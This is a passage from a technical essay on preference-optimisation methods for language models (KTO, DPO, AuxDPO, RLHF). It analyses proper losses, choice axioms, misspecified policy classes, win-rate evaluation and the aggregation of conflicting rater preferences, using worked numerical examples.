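| KTO, straight line as the value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The third row comes closest to human loss aversion, and it did much worse than equal weights. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, the reverse of the human tendency to weight losses more. They suggest that weighting undesirable examples more may suit tasks such as avoiding toxic output, where preventing bad answers matters more.

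Replacing the S-shaped value function with log σ removed nearly all of KTO's advantage over DPO, so the S shape did help. But an S-shaped function also gives little weight to examples whose labels look implausible, as Hölder-DPO does. At β(s − z₀) = −5, a desirable example has a gradient weight of 0.007 in standard KTO and 0.99 with log σ. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this robustness to noise as one explanation of KTO's success, and warn that it can also make KTO ignore correct but difficult examples. The experiment does not show whether the S shape helps because people perceive value that way or because some labels are wrong. The second explanation is simpler. KTO applies the curve to the change in a text's log-probability, which people reading the text do not see, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for money is "almost certainly different" from one for text.

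### Proper losses and Bregman divergences

The second framework starts from forecasting instead of psychology. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind Square χPO) builds on the theory of proper losses that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1971. Savage asked how to score forecasters so that they get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The table shows the average loss for three forecasts when the true chance of rain is 70%.

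| Forecast | Log loss | Squared error | Absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Log loss and squared error are proper, meaning that forecasting the true probability gives the lowest average loss. Under absolute error, a forecaster can lower the average loss by exaggerating the chance of the more likely outcome. If we read KTO's sigmoid as the predicted chance of approval, KTO with equal weights uses absolute error, so it pushes the prediction towards certainty for any majority, however small.

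The extra loss from a dishonest forecast is its regret. For a forecast of 90% here, the regret is 0.15 under log loss and 0.04 under squared error. The regret of any proper loss is a Bregman divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − (p − q) · φ′(q)

where p is the truth, q is the forecast and φ(p) is minus the lowest average loss possible when the truth is p. The function φ is convex, and D is the height of its curve at p above the tangent drawn at q. With several outcomes, p and q are lists of probabilities and φ′ is a gradient. Log loss gives φ(p) = Σ p log p, and D is then the KL divergence. So DPO uses log loss twice, once in its final loss and once in the KL penalty of the RLHF objective.

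Zhou and colleagues generalise the objective by replacing the KL penalty with any Bregman divergence. They argue that because training happens in rounds, the policy from one round should be the best reference for the next, whatever the rewards. They formalise this by requiring the penalty to come from a proper loss. But the chi-squared penalty in χPO is also lowest when policy and reference are equal, even though it is not a Bregman divergence. The framework excludes it because the underlying loss must also be an average over outcomes, as a forecaster's score is. They acknowledge that χPO and f-DPO fall outside their framework.

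Changing the penalty can change the policy in unexpected ways. For example, a squared penalty can remove a response entirely, which the KL penalty never does. In the two-response example with an even reference and a reward gap of ln 4, a penalty of β times the squared distance between policy and reference gives A an optimal probability of 85% at β = 1 and 100% at β = 0.5. Under the KL penalty, the probabilities are 80% and 94%.

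Zhou and colleagues also prove that, for three or more responses, the log loss is the only proper loss in which the loss on each response depends only on that response's probability. Anyone who wants a proper loss and keeps DPO's simple form therefore has to keep the KL penalty. This is a stronger reason for the KL penalty than DPO's derivation gives, though it matters only to someone who wants the penalty to be a regret.

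### A choice rule with lotteries and abstention

To model the rater, Zhou and colleagues replace Bradley-Terry with axioms based on 1974 work by the mathematician Jean-Paul Doignon and the psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne. The 1974 theory assumed "solvability", which requires an option for every intermediate strength of preference, and so infinitely many options. Zhou and colleagues fill the gaps between a finite number of responses with lotteries, an approach they take from the economist Mark Machina. In an even lottery between A and B, a coin toss decides which response the rater sees. If A beats C 30% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the lottery beats C 50% of the time.

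Raters may also decline to choose. Two options are comparable if raters never decline to choose between them. The following axioms apply to lotteries as well as to single responses.

- Any option is comparable with a copy of itself.
- If one option is comparable with two others, and raters prefer it to both or prefer both to it, then those two are comparable with each other.
- If raters prefer a to b, a chain of comparable options leads from a to b, with each option preferred to the next.
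- If the preference for a over b is at least as strong as for d over e, and b over c at least as strong as e over f, then a over c is at least as strong as d over f.

From these, Zhou and colleagues derive the rule

P(a ≻ b) = F(u(a) − u(b)), with F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1

where u is a utility and F is a strictly increasing curve. The shortfall from 1 is the probability that the rater declines. Bradley-Terry is the case F = σ, in which nobody declines.

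The rule drops the logistic curve and doesn't need random utilities, but it still assigns each response a single utility, and choices still depend only on differences in utility. Like every rule with a fixed curve, it implies strong transitivity, so no choice of F can fit the raters in the earlier typo example or raters whose preferences form a cycle.

The treatment of abstention has a more basic problem. Suppose raters choose A 50% of the time, choose B 30%, and decline 20%. Suppose they are then offered two copies of an even lottery between A and B, with a separate coin toss for each copy, as the lottery formula assumes. The copies produce different responses half the time, and raters decline in 20% of those cases, or 10% overall. But the first axiom forbids declining between copies of the same lottery, so the axioms, taken literally, rule out abstention altogether.

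Restricting the first axiom to single responses would remove this contradiction, and the proof appears to need the axiom only for single responses. Even then, the probability of declining to choose would depend only on the size of the utility gap and would be zero at a tie. Zhou and colleagues motivate abstention with two candidates for a keynote talk whose profiles are too different to compare. If those candidates had equal utility, the rule would imply that nobody declines to choose between them.

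SimPO's target margin γ suggests a more plausible pattern. Zhou and colleagues interpret it as the curve F(z) = σ(z − γ). At γ = 1, raters would decline to choose 46% of the time at a tie and 10% of the time at a gap of 3, as people might if they skip close calls. But raters would also sometimes decline to choose between identical responses, which breaks the first axiom.

Lotteries are a problem for Bradley-Terry too. If B beats A 90% of the time, an even lottery between them beats A 70% of the time and loses to B 70% of the time, so two steps of 70% add up to 90%. Between ordinary responses, two steps of 70% add up to only 84.5% under Bradley-Terry. This violates the last axiom, which requires equal steps to have equal totals. If responses exist at every level of utility, only a straight-line F avoids this conflict. The older theory, which has no lotteries, allows Bradley-Terry.

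### Any loss with any choice curve

The main theorem still holds despite these problems because its proof uses no axioms about raters. The theorem shows that for any loss f(m) that strictly decreases as the margin m rises, and any strictly increasing choice curve F, some proper loss connects the two.

The proof is constructive. Let P = F(m) be the predicted probability that A beats B. When B wins, the loss is f(−m), which we can rewrite as a function ℓ₀(P). For the case when A wins, define a second function ℓ₁ whose slope is −((1 − P)/P) · ℓ₀′(P). If A's true share is q, the average loss has slope

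ℓ₀′(P) · (P − q)/P

This is negative when P is below q and positive when P is above it, so the average is lowest when P equals q. The argument doesn't require f to be convex. The Savage loss, for example, is proper but not convex in the margin. But f must keep falling, which excludes IPO.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers can "completely forget the human choice part". They are right in one respect, because training minimises the average of f(m), and that calculation doesn't include F. Someone who believes in Bradley-Terry would train exactly the same policy as someone who believes in Thurstone's normal curve if both used the same f. The policy's success therefore can't be evidence for one theory over the other, and KTO's success is likewise weak evidence for prospect theory.

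However, the training loss is not always the proper loss that the theorem constructs. When A wins, training uses f(m), which equals ℓ₀(1 − P) if nobody declines, and never uses ℓ₁(P). ℓ₀(1 − P) and ℓ₁(P) are equal for DPO with Bradley-Terry, but not for every combination of loss and theory. Suppose raters prefer A 80% of the time. DPO's loss is then lowest at a margin of ln 4 (about 1.39), whichever theory the developer holds. The logistic curve converts this margin to the correct 80%, but the standard normal curve converts it to 92%.

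Each loss in fact has a choice curve of its own. The average loss for a pair, q · f(m) + (1 − q) · f(−m), has zero slope when

q = f′(−m)/[f′(m) + f′(−m)]

The table shows what this implies for four losses.

| f(m) | Share q at margin m | Margin at 80% | Margin at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| log(1 + exp(−m)), as in DPO | σ(m) | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| exp(−m), as in AdaBoost | σ(2m) | 0.69 | 2.30 |
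| (m − 1)², as in GPO's version of IPO | (1 + m)/2 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 1/(1 + exp(m)), the shape of KTO's loss | none | unlimited | unlimited |

All four losses favour the majority's response, so a developer who only wants the right order within a pair needs no theory of choice. The theory matters when deciding how strongly the policy should favour that response. If raters follow Thurstone's curve, the utility gap behind a 99% majority is 2.8 times the gap behind an 80% majority. For any β, the ratio is 3.3 under DPO and 1.6 under IPO. A developer can therefore justify training with DPO's loss without assuming Bradley-Terry, but the claim that DPO finds the RLHF optimum for the raters' true utilities still requires that assumption.

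### Evidence for non-convex losses

The theorem allows non-convex losses but doesn't show that they are better. Zhou and colleagues tried one on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For a positive setting a, their loss equals exp(−m) until the margin m falls below log(2/a), and then levels off towards a. A badly misranked pair therefore has little influence, as in KTO. A Gemini model compared the results with those of plain exponential loss on AlpacaEval 2, and the scores were averaged over two runs.

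| a | Win rate against exponential loss |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 53.0% |
| 6 | 54.5% |
| 10 | 44.6% |

As a grows, the new loss approaches the exponential loss, so its win rate should approach 50%. At a = 10 the two differ only for margins below −1.6, yet the new loss trailed by more than it led at either of the other two settings. Differences between training runs could explain all three results. The experiment also compared the new loss with exponential loss, which is unusually sensitive to bad labels, rather than with DPO. Zhou and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and it gives developers no practical reason to change losses.

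In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) instead relax the convexity of f, the function that defines an f-divergence penalty. They show that a DPO-like derivation can still work when f is not convex, and identify a condition on f that is necessary to stop the probabilities of both winner and loser from falling towards zero. SquaredPO, a loss whose f allows the derivation and meets this condition, performed competitively with DPO. The non-convex function has a specific purpose here, but it concerns the reference policy, not how raters choose.

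## Limited policy classes and uneven comparisons

DPO's derivation assumes that the network can represent any distribution over responses, which no real network can. DPO may therefore miss the policy that RLHF would find, even with unlimited labels, perfect optimisation and raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In that case, the policy DPO finds depends on how often raters compared each pair of responses.

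### What a misspecified model converges to

Statisticians have a general account of what happens when no member of a family of models matches the process that produced the data. The econometrician Halbert White (1982), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of misspecified models*, showed that the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to a definite limit. If g is the true distribution and f_θ is the model with parameters θ, then

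E[log f_θ] = E[log g] − KL(g ‖ f_θ)

where the averages are over data from g. The first term on the right does not depend on θ, so maximum likelihood finds the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. That member may or may not give the right value for the quantity someone cares about. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book in *The Bactra Review*, adds that the estimates often still follow a normal distribution around their limit, so a stable fit is no sign that the model is right.

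The closest member of the class depends on where the data lie. Suppose the truth is the curve y = x² and someone fits a straight line by least squares. The slope is 1 if the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. If the truth were a straight line, both samples would give the same slope.

In preference learning, each x is a pair of responses, and the comparison distribution determines how often each pair appears in the data. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that no set of scores can reproduce and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. As the sample grew, the error in the fitted scores, measured against the closest Bradley-Terry model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. But at the largest sample size, the predicted preference probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with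 2.8 points when the simulated preferences followed a Bradley-Terry model.

### A policy with one parameter

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, apply this theory to DPO. They assume that preferences do follow Bradley-Terry, with a true reward r, and ask what happens if no policy in the class has a matching implicit reward r_θ. With unlimited labels, minimising the DPO loss is the same as minimising

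Σ n(a, b) · KL(σ(r(a) − r(b)) ‖ σ(r_θ(a) − r_θ(b)))

where the sum is over pairs of responses and n(a, b) is the number of times raters compared a with b. If some policy's implicit reward matches r up to a constant, every term is zero for that policy, whatever the counts are. Otherwise, improving the fit on some pairs worsens it on others, and the counts decide which pairs matter most. Comparison frequency is thus a hidden weight in the loss.

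Gopalan and colleagues show how harmful this can be with an example of three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, t, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(t), exp(−t) and 1. Training starts at t = 0, where all three are equally likely. No value of t ranks all three correctly. A negative t favours the second response, which is the best, but also makes the first less likely than the third, which is the worst.

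Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βt, −βt and 0. Fitting each pair exactly would therefore take a different value of βt.

| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | βt that matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First minus second | −1 | 2βt | −0.5 |
| First minus third | 1 | βt | 1 |
| Second minus third | 2 | −βt | −2 |

Writing n₁₂ for the number of comparisons of the first response with the second, and so on, the DPO loss is lowest when

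n₁₃ · [σ(βt) − σ(1)] + n₂₃ · [σ(βt) − σ(−2)] + 2n₁₂ · [σ(2βt) − σ(−1)] = 0

The solution is βt = −0.43 if raters compare all pairs equally often, and βt = 0.40 if they compare the first and third responses ten times as often as each of the other pairs. The sign changes when that ratio is about 3.6. The table gives the resulting policies at β = 1, along with the policy that RLHF finds in the same class when given the true reward.

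| Policy | t | First | Second (best) | Third | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, uneven counts | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

With uneven counts, DPO ranks the first response above the second and lowers the expected reward from its starting value. A smaller β amplifies the effect of the counts. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the first response 98% of the time with uneven counts and the second 99% of the time with equal counts.

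This failure comes from the limited policy class, not from noisy labels, scarce data, poor optimisation or a lack of coverage. Every response has a probability of one third under the reference, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely as the reference does. The coverage condition that Song and colleagues require of DPO therefore holds, but it is not sufficient when the policy class is limited. The failure is also worse than the familiar one in which the winner and loser both lose probability, because here the best response becomes less likely and an inferior one more likely.

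### Why RLHF finds a different policy

RLHF fits the reward before the policy's limitations have any effect. A flexible enough reward model can match all three gaps at once, so the counts don't matter. RLHF's second stage then cannot lower the expected reward below the reference policy's. The reference policy incurs no KL penalty, so any policy that does at least as well on the RLHF objective must have at least as much expected reward.

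Gopalan and colleagues work out what the second stage does when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference. The result is a natural gradient step, which measures the size of a change by its effect on the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. With one parameter, the change in t is approximately

Cov(r, s) / (β · Var(s))

where s(y) is the rate at which the log-probability of response y rises with t, and the covariance and variance are over responses from the reference policy. In the example s is 1, −1 and 0, and the formula gives (r₁ − r₂)/(2β), or −0.5/β. The third response's reward drops out, so RLHF would take the same step if that reward were 1 instead of 0. DPO cannot ignore it, because it must use the same parameter to explain every comparison that involves the third response.

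DPO approximates the same step if the pairs are independent draws from the reference policy. When reward gaps are small, the DPO loss is close to a constant plus a weighted sum of squared differences between the true and implicit gaps. With pairs drawn from the reference, that sum is proportional to the variance of r − r_θ under the reference, and the step given by the formula minimizes this variance. With a limited policy class, DPO therefore needs an assumption about where the comparisons came from that it does not need with an unrestricted class.

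In the example, a uniform reference would produce the three pairs equally often. With equal counts, DPO's answer is −0.43, which is close to −0.5, and the two differ because the reward gaps are not small. The harmful counts could not have come from that reference, even though the paper's general set-up draws both responses from it. But developers could realistically get such counts if they use comparisons of other models' responses, such as the Qwen3 pairs in Olmo 3's data.

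Even equal counts can lower expected reward. Suppose training starts at t = 2, where the policy gives the first response 87% of the time, the second 2% and the third 12%. With equal counts and β = 1, DPO lowers t, which moves probability mostly from the first response to the third, and expected reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. If the pairs appear as often as this starting policy would produce them, DPO raises t and expected reward rises to 0.93. Gopalan (2025), in the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, says that in general no one can predict whether the outcome will be good or bad. This warning is fair for a downloaded dataset, but a developer can do better by sampling pairs from the starting model.

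### AuxDPO

The repair that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward during training. The offsets may vary only in directions that do not affect the local RLHF solution. In the example, this means that the first two responses share one offset and the third has its own. Call the difference between these two offsets d. The three gaps then become

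first minus second: 2βt = −1

first minus third: βt + d = 1

second minus third: −βt + d = 2

All three equations hold when βt = −0.5 and d = 1.5. Because every pair now fits exactly, the counts no longer matter, and t is the RLHF step for large β. The match is poor at smaller β. For example, at β = 1, AuxDPO's expected reward is 1.20, compared with 1.42 for RLHF. The AuxDPO theorem requires a sufficiently large β, and DPO's usual value of 0.1 may be far too small.

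For a language model, AuxDPO has two offsets per comparison, one for each response. The offsets are restricted so that the reference model's log-probability gradients, each multiplied by its response's offset, add up to zero. With billions of parameters and far fewer responses, these gradients are almost certainly linearly independent. If they are, only offsets of zero satisfy the restriction exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The working version replaces the restriction with a penalty on each batch and keeps the offsets away from zero to avoid what the paper calls the trivial solution. This departs from the theory, so the method may help for another reason, such as an offset absorbing an implausible label.

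The diagnosis is also weaker if the gradients for all the compared responses are linearly independent. A small change in the parameters can then produce any combination of small implicit rewards on those responses, so fitting one training pair does not require fitting another less well. Pairs would conflict only over the much larger set of texts that the model could write, or when developers train only a small part of the network.

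AuxDPO nevertheless did well in experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. Gopalan and colleagues trained the models either on UltraFeedback or on part of the test benchmark, and measured how often the better of two given answers had the higher log-probability. AuxDPO improved this accuracy more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. They also checked the 8-billion-parameter model's generated answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. DPOP in the table is a variant of DPO that penalises a fall in the better answer's probability.

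| Method | Correct after training on UltraFeedback | Correct after training on MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Another experiment trained only the last layers, or small adapters in the last layer. The paper reports that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in this setting, as one would expect if a limited policy class were the problem. But none of these language-model experiments included two-stage RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO moves a model toward the RLHF policy.

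### When the reward model is limited too

RLHF's advantage in the three-response example depends on its reward model. If that model could express only rewards of the form (v, −v, 0), fitting it to the uneven data would give v = 0.40, and RLHF would end with the same bad policy as DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods in each case, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measures a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

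| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Policy class contains the optimum** | Both methods find it | DPO finds it; RLHF may do worse |
| **Policy class does not** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may do worse | Equal if both classes express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

They also consider online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training. If the policy class is limited and the reward model is not, online DPO can still do worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make the two objectives agree. So drawing pairs from a suitable policy is only an approximate fix. If both classes are limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO, because it collects new comparisons as the policy changes.

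It is unclear which case is most realistic. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, which suggests that the reward model was the more limited of the two. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token. The right probability for a token depends on the rewards of every continuation and on how likely the reference policy is to write each one, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

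They support this with a theorem about a task with two tokens, in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. Reward learning can reach an error of about k · log(d)/n with n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, DPO's lower bound is about 14 times the reward learner's error, ignoring constants. But this reward learner must find the best set of k features, which is generally too slow to compute. For a practical estimator, the guaranteed error is about √(k · log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least about d², and in that range the practical guarantee is no better than DPO's bound. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for reward models that people can train.

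Shi and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 Large, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. When the policy was fully trainable and RLHF used a weak reward model, online DPO won. Online DPO also won when both the policy and the reward model were limited, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak. In separate tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model recovered preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, especially with few comparisons.

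### Choosing which pairs to compare

A developer who controls the data can make Bradley-Terry exact by drawing winners from one source, p₊, and losers independently from another, p₋. The scores are then log(p₊/p₋). If the losers come from the reference policy, DPO's optimum at β = 1 is π_ref · (p₊/π_ref) = p₊, so an unrestricted policy would learn the winners' distribution. A smaller β exaggerates the differences between the two sources.

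Editing breaks this independence. If someone produces each winner by correcting the loser, both will be about the same topic, such as chemistry. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence as a warning that Bradley-Terry may not fit, but it isn't proof, because dependent pairs can still have preferences that follow a single set of scores. Even when winners and losers are independent, a network from a limited policy class may be unable to represent log(p₊/p₋).

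Even when the model family contains the true reward, the choice of pairs affects how much data is needed. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors. One is the size of the true reward gaps, since a small estimation error can reverse a small gap. The other is connectivity, defined as the smallest value over all pairs of candidate reward functions f and g of

E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g)

where Δf is the gap that f assigns to a compared pair, the average is over the comparison distribution, and the variance is over the responses to a prompt on which the reward model will be tested. If two candidates agree on every compared pair but differ on the test responses, connectivity is zero and no amount of data can decide between them.

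To see whether this matters in practice, they trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average fitted gap | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers, beats the two safety-oriented datasets despite its smaller gaps, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its connectivity. But four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other differences. HH has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy.

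### Win rate as the standard

The comparisons so far rank policies by true reward, which nobody observes outside simulations. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) examine which evaluations can be supported by preference data without assuming that a reward exists. They impose two requirements. *Preference-consistency* requires that when there is one prompt, and the model always gives one response and its rival always gives another, the evaluation is an increasing function h of the probability that raters prefer the model's response. *Prevalence-consistency* requires that if a model behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its score is 70% of A's score plus 30% of B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of rivals.

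Any policy is a mixture of policies that each give a single response, so the two requirements leave only

E[h(P(y ≻ y₀ | x))]

with y drawn from the model and y₀ from the rival. If h(q) = q, this is the ordinary win rate. The formula is the first part of the ΨPO objective, with h in place of Ψ. The theorem therefore supports that form of objective but leaves open the choice of h, which is what separates IPO from RLHF.

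The word "only" in the theorem depends on prevalence-consistency, a strong requirement that rules out any credit for variety. If raters like two jokes equally, a model that alternates between them must score the same as one that always tells the first. Someone who cares about variety, or about the worst response a model might give, has reason to reject the requirement.

A lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate, so the loss is not a reliable guide during training. In the three-response example with uneven counts, moving from t = 0 to t = 0.40 lowers the average DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.669, but the policy's win rate against the starting policy falls from 50% to 47.9%. Its KL divergence from the reference also rises, so both parts of the RLHF objective get worse. One cause is that DPO weights pairs by their frequency in the data, not by how often the current policy would produce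 them. Zhang and Ranganath show that fresh samples do not fully solve the problem, because the loss measures how well the model predicts preferences, not how often raters prefer its responses. They recommend using win rate instead of DPO loss to decide when to stop training.

Their criticism also applies to the first set of AuxDPO results, which report accuracy on fixed pairs, because the model might rarely write either response in a pair. The MMLU-Pro results for generated answers are better evidence, since they test what the model produces.

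Imitating the winning responses has a different limit. If both responses in each pair come from the starting model, perfect imitation gives a win rate against that model of

½ + 2 · Var(w)

where w is a response's average probability of beating another response from the model, and the variance is over the model's responses to a prompt. In the three-response example with a uniform start, this is 55.5%, while always giving the second response would win 70.4% of the time. Imitation therefore gains little when a model's responses are all about equally good.

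By this standard, RLHF should beat DPO, and DPO should beat imitation. Zhang and Ranganath tested the prediction with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a judge model both to label the training data and to score the results. Imitation did about as well as the theory predicted, but RLHF fell well short. Replacing its learned reward model with the judge's preferences should have helped, but made it worse. On the HH data, RLHF's win rate over the starting model was between 55% and 70% with the learned reward, depending on β, and between 42% and 55% with the judge's preferences. Across all their RLHF variants, the final training loss predicted the win rate, while neither β nor the source of the preferences did so reliably. In these runs, difficulty in optimising the objective mattered more than the choice of target, and the comparisons of ideal RLHF and DPO leave out that difficulty.

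## Pooling the judgements of many people into one score

The examples of limited policy classes assumed that everyone's choices reflected one true reward. Real comparisons come from many people, and developers usually pool them without using the raters' identities. Even if each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the pooled choices may not. In that case, no single score can fit them, no matter how large the reward model is.

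### Two populations that no score fits

Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. The reward gaps within each group are large, so its members almost always choose according to their ranking. Two of the three groups prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability about 2/3. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who noticed that majority preferences can be circular.

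The log-odds for each pair are ln 2, so the cycle sum is 3 ln 2, or 2.08, whereas Bradley-Terry requires zero. If raters see all pairs equally often, the three responses are symmetric, so the best single score rates them equally and predicts 50% for every pair, with an average loss of 0.693. Predicting the true probabilities would give a loss of 0.637. Using one score therefore adds about 0.057 nats of loss per comparison (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural).

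Bradley-Terry can also fail when the majority's order is consistent. Suppose 70% of people rank a above b above c and 30% have the reverse order, again with large gaps. Then a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each 70% of the time. Given the first two probabilities, Bradley-Terry implies that a beats c 84.5% of the time, and the cycle sum is 0.85.

| Pair | Actual share for the first | Best single score |
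| --- | --- | --- |
| a over b | 70% | 64% |
| b over c | 70% | 64% |
| a over c | 70% | 76% |

Here the best score ranks every pair correctly and loses only 0.008 nats per comparison. The same data could come from people who all agree but have 30% of their labels flipped at random. A correction for random labelling errors would therefore treat the minority's views as mistakes.

It is unclear how often real preferences form cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each rater's ranking is drawn uniformly at random, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But people's rankings agree far more than random ones do, at least on prompts with a clear best answer.

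### Errors that a larger model cannot remove

Wills and colleagues separate DPO's excess loss into three parts. They measure the preference structure by the triangle-curl, which is the average squared cycle sum over three responses drawn independently from the comparison distribution. If all log-odds are finite, it is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. With high probability,

excess loss ≤ capacity term + triangle-curl/24 + estimation term

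The capacity term shrinks as the network grows. The estimation term shrinks with more comparisons but can rise with a larger network. The triangle-curl depends only on the raters and on which responses they compare, so neither a larger network nor more labels reduces it.

In the 2/3 cycle, three independent draws are all different 2/9 of the time, so the triangle-curl is 2/9 × 2.08², or 0.96, and the bound's middle term is 0.040. The bound is nearly exact here, since the actual loss is 0.038 per draw when averaged over all draws, including the third that pair a response with itself and have zero loss.

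Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss, which, unlike the upper bound, shows that the error is unavoidable. The lower bound is δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, provided that the true and predicted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ. For the cycle, this guarantees a loss of nearly 0.018. The bound is uninformative for unanimous preferences, which require δ to be zero.

The theorem's capacity term applies to policies that reweight the reference by a neural network's score, which are simpler than a language model that computes its own probabilities. The guarantee also improves slowly as the network grows. With 100 inputs and the smoothest scores the theorem covers, halving the capacity term requires increasing the product of the network's depth and width by a factor of about 33 million. So the theorem shows that preference structure sets a floor, but not that today's models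 are close to it.

### Richer representations

A reward model usually turns a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess loss into an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss is the information lost when the embedding merges responses that raters distinguish. The agreement cost is the loss from fitting one score to the preferences that remain visible in the embedding.

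They illustrate this with the 2/3 cycle. If the embedding merges a and c, the merged response beats b half the time, since a beats b with probability 2/3 and c beats b with probability 1/3. The cycle disappears, and the whole loss of 0.038 is embedding loss. If the embedding separates all three responses, the cycle is visible, the embedding loss is zero, and the whole 0.038 is agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated raters and three real datasets: joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). As the embedding became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and they conclude that both very small and very large representations can be worse.

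That conclusion doesn't follow from the decomposition. A score computed from a richer embedding doesn't have to depend on the added detail, so it can reproduce any score available before. With unlimited data and exact fitting, the total can never rise. The rises in the experiments probably come from the fitting, which used gradient descent with shrinking steps. For DPO, Dong and colleagues kept one policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group of merged responses, so the policy never adapted to the extra detail. Richer representations do expose more disagreement, but this alone is no reason to avoid them.

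### Borda counts

Training produces a score even when no score fits the judgements. In that case, as the comparison of DPO with IPO showed, an unrestricted model ranks responses by average win rate if pairs are independent draws. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to Zermelo's work on chess players.

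Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to hidden context, their term for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes who the rater is and which instructions they had. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot stops mentioning the grant, which helps the majority slightly and harms the minority a great deal.

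Suppose 80% of students prefer another answer to the grant answer by a reward gap of 1, and the other 20% prefer the grant answer by a gap of 8.

| | Share of students | Gap in favour of the grant answer | Chance of choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher income | 80% | −1 | 27% |
| Lower income | 20% | 8 | 99.97% |
| All students | 100% | 0.8 on average | 41.5% |

The average gap favours the grant answer, but most labels favour the other one. The fitted gap is ln(0.415/0.585), or −0.34. With an even reference policy and β = 0.1, the chatbot gives the grant answer 3% of the time, whereas maximising average reward would make it give that answer almost every time. The minority's strong preference has little effect because a choice probability cannot exceed 1, so a gap of 80 would produce practically the same labels as a gap of 8.

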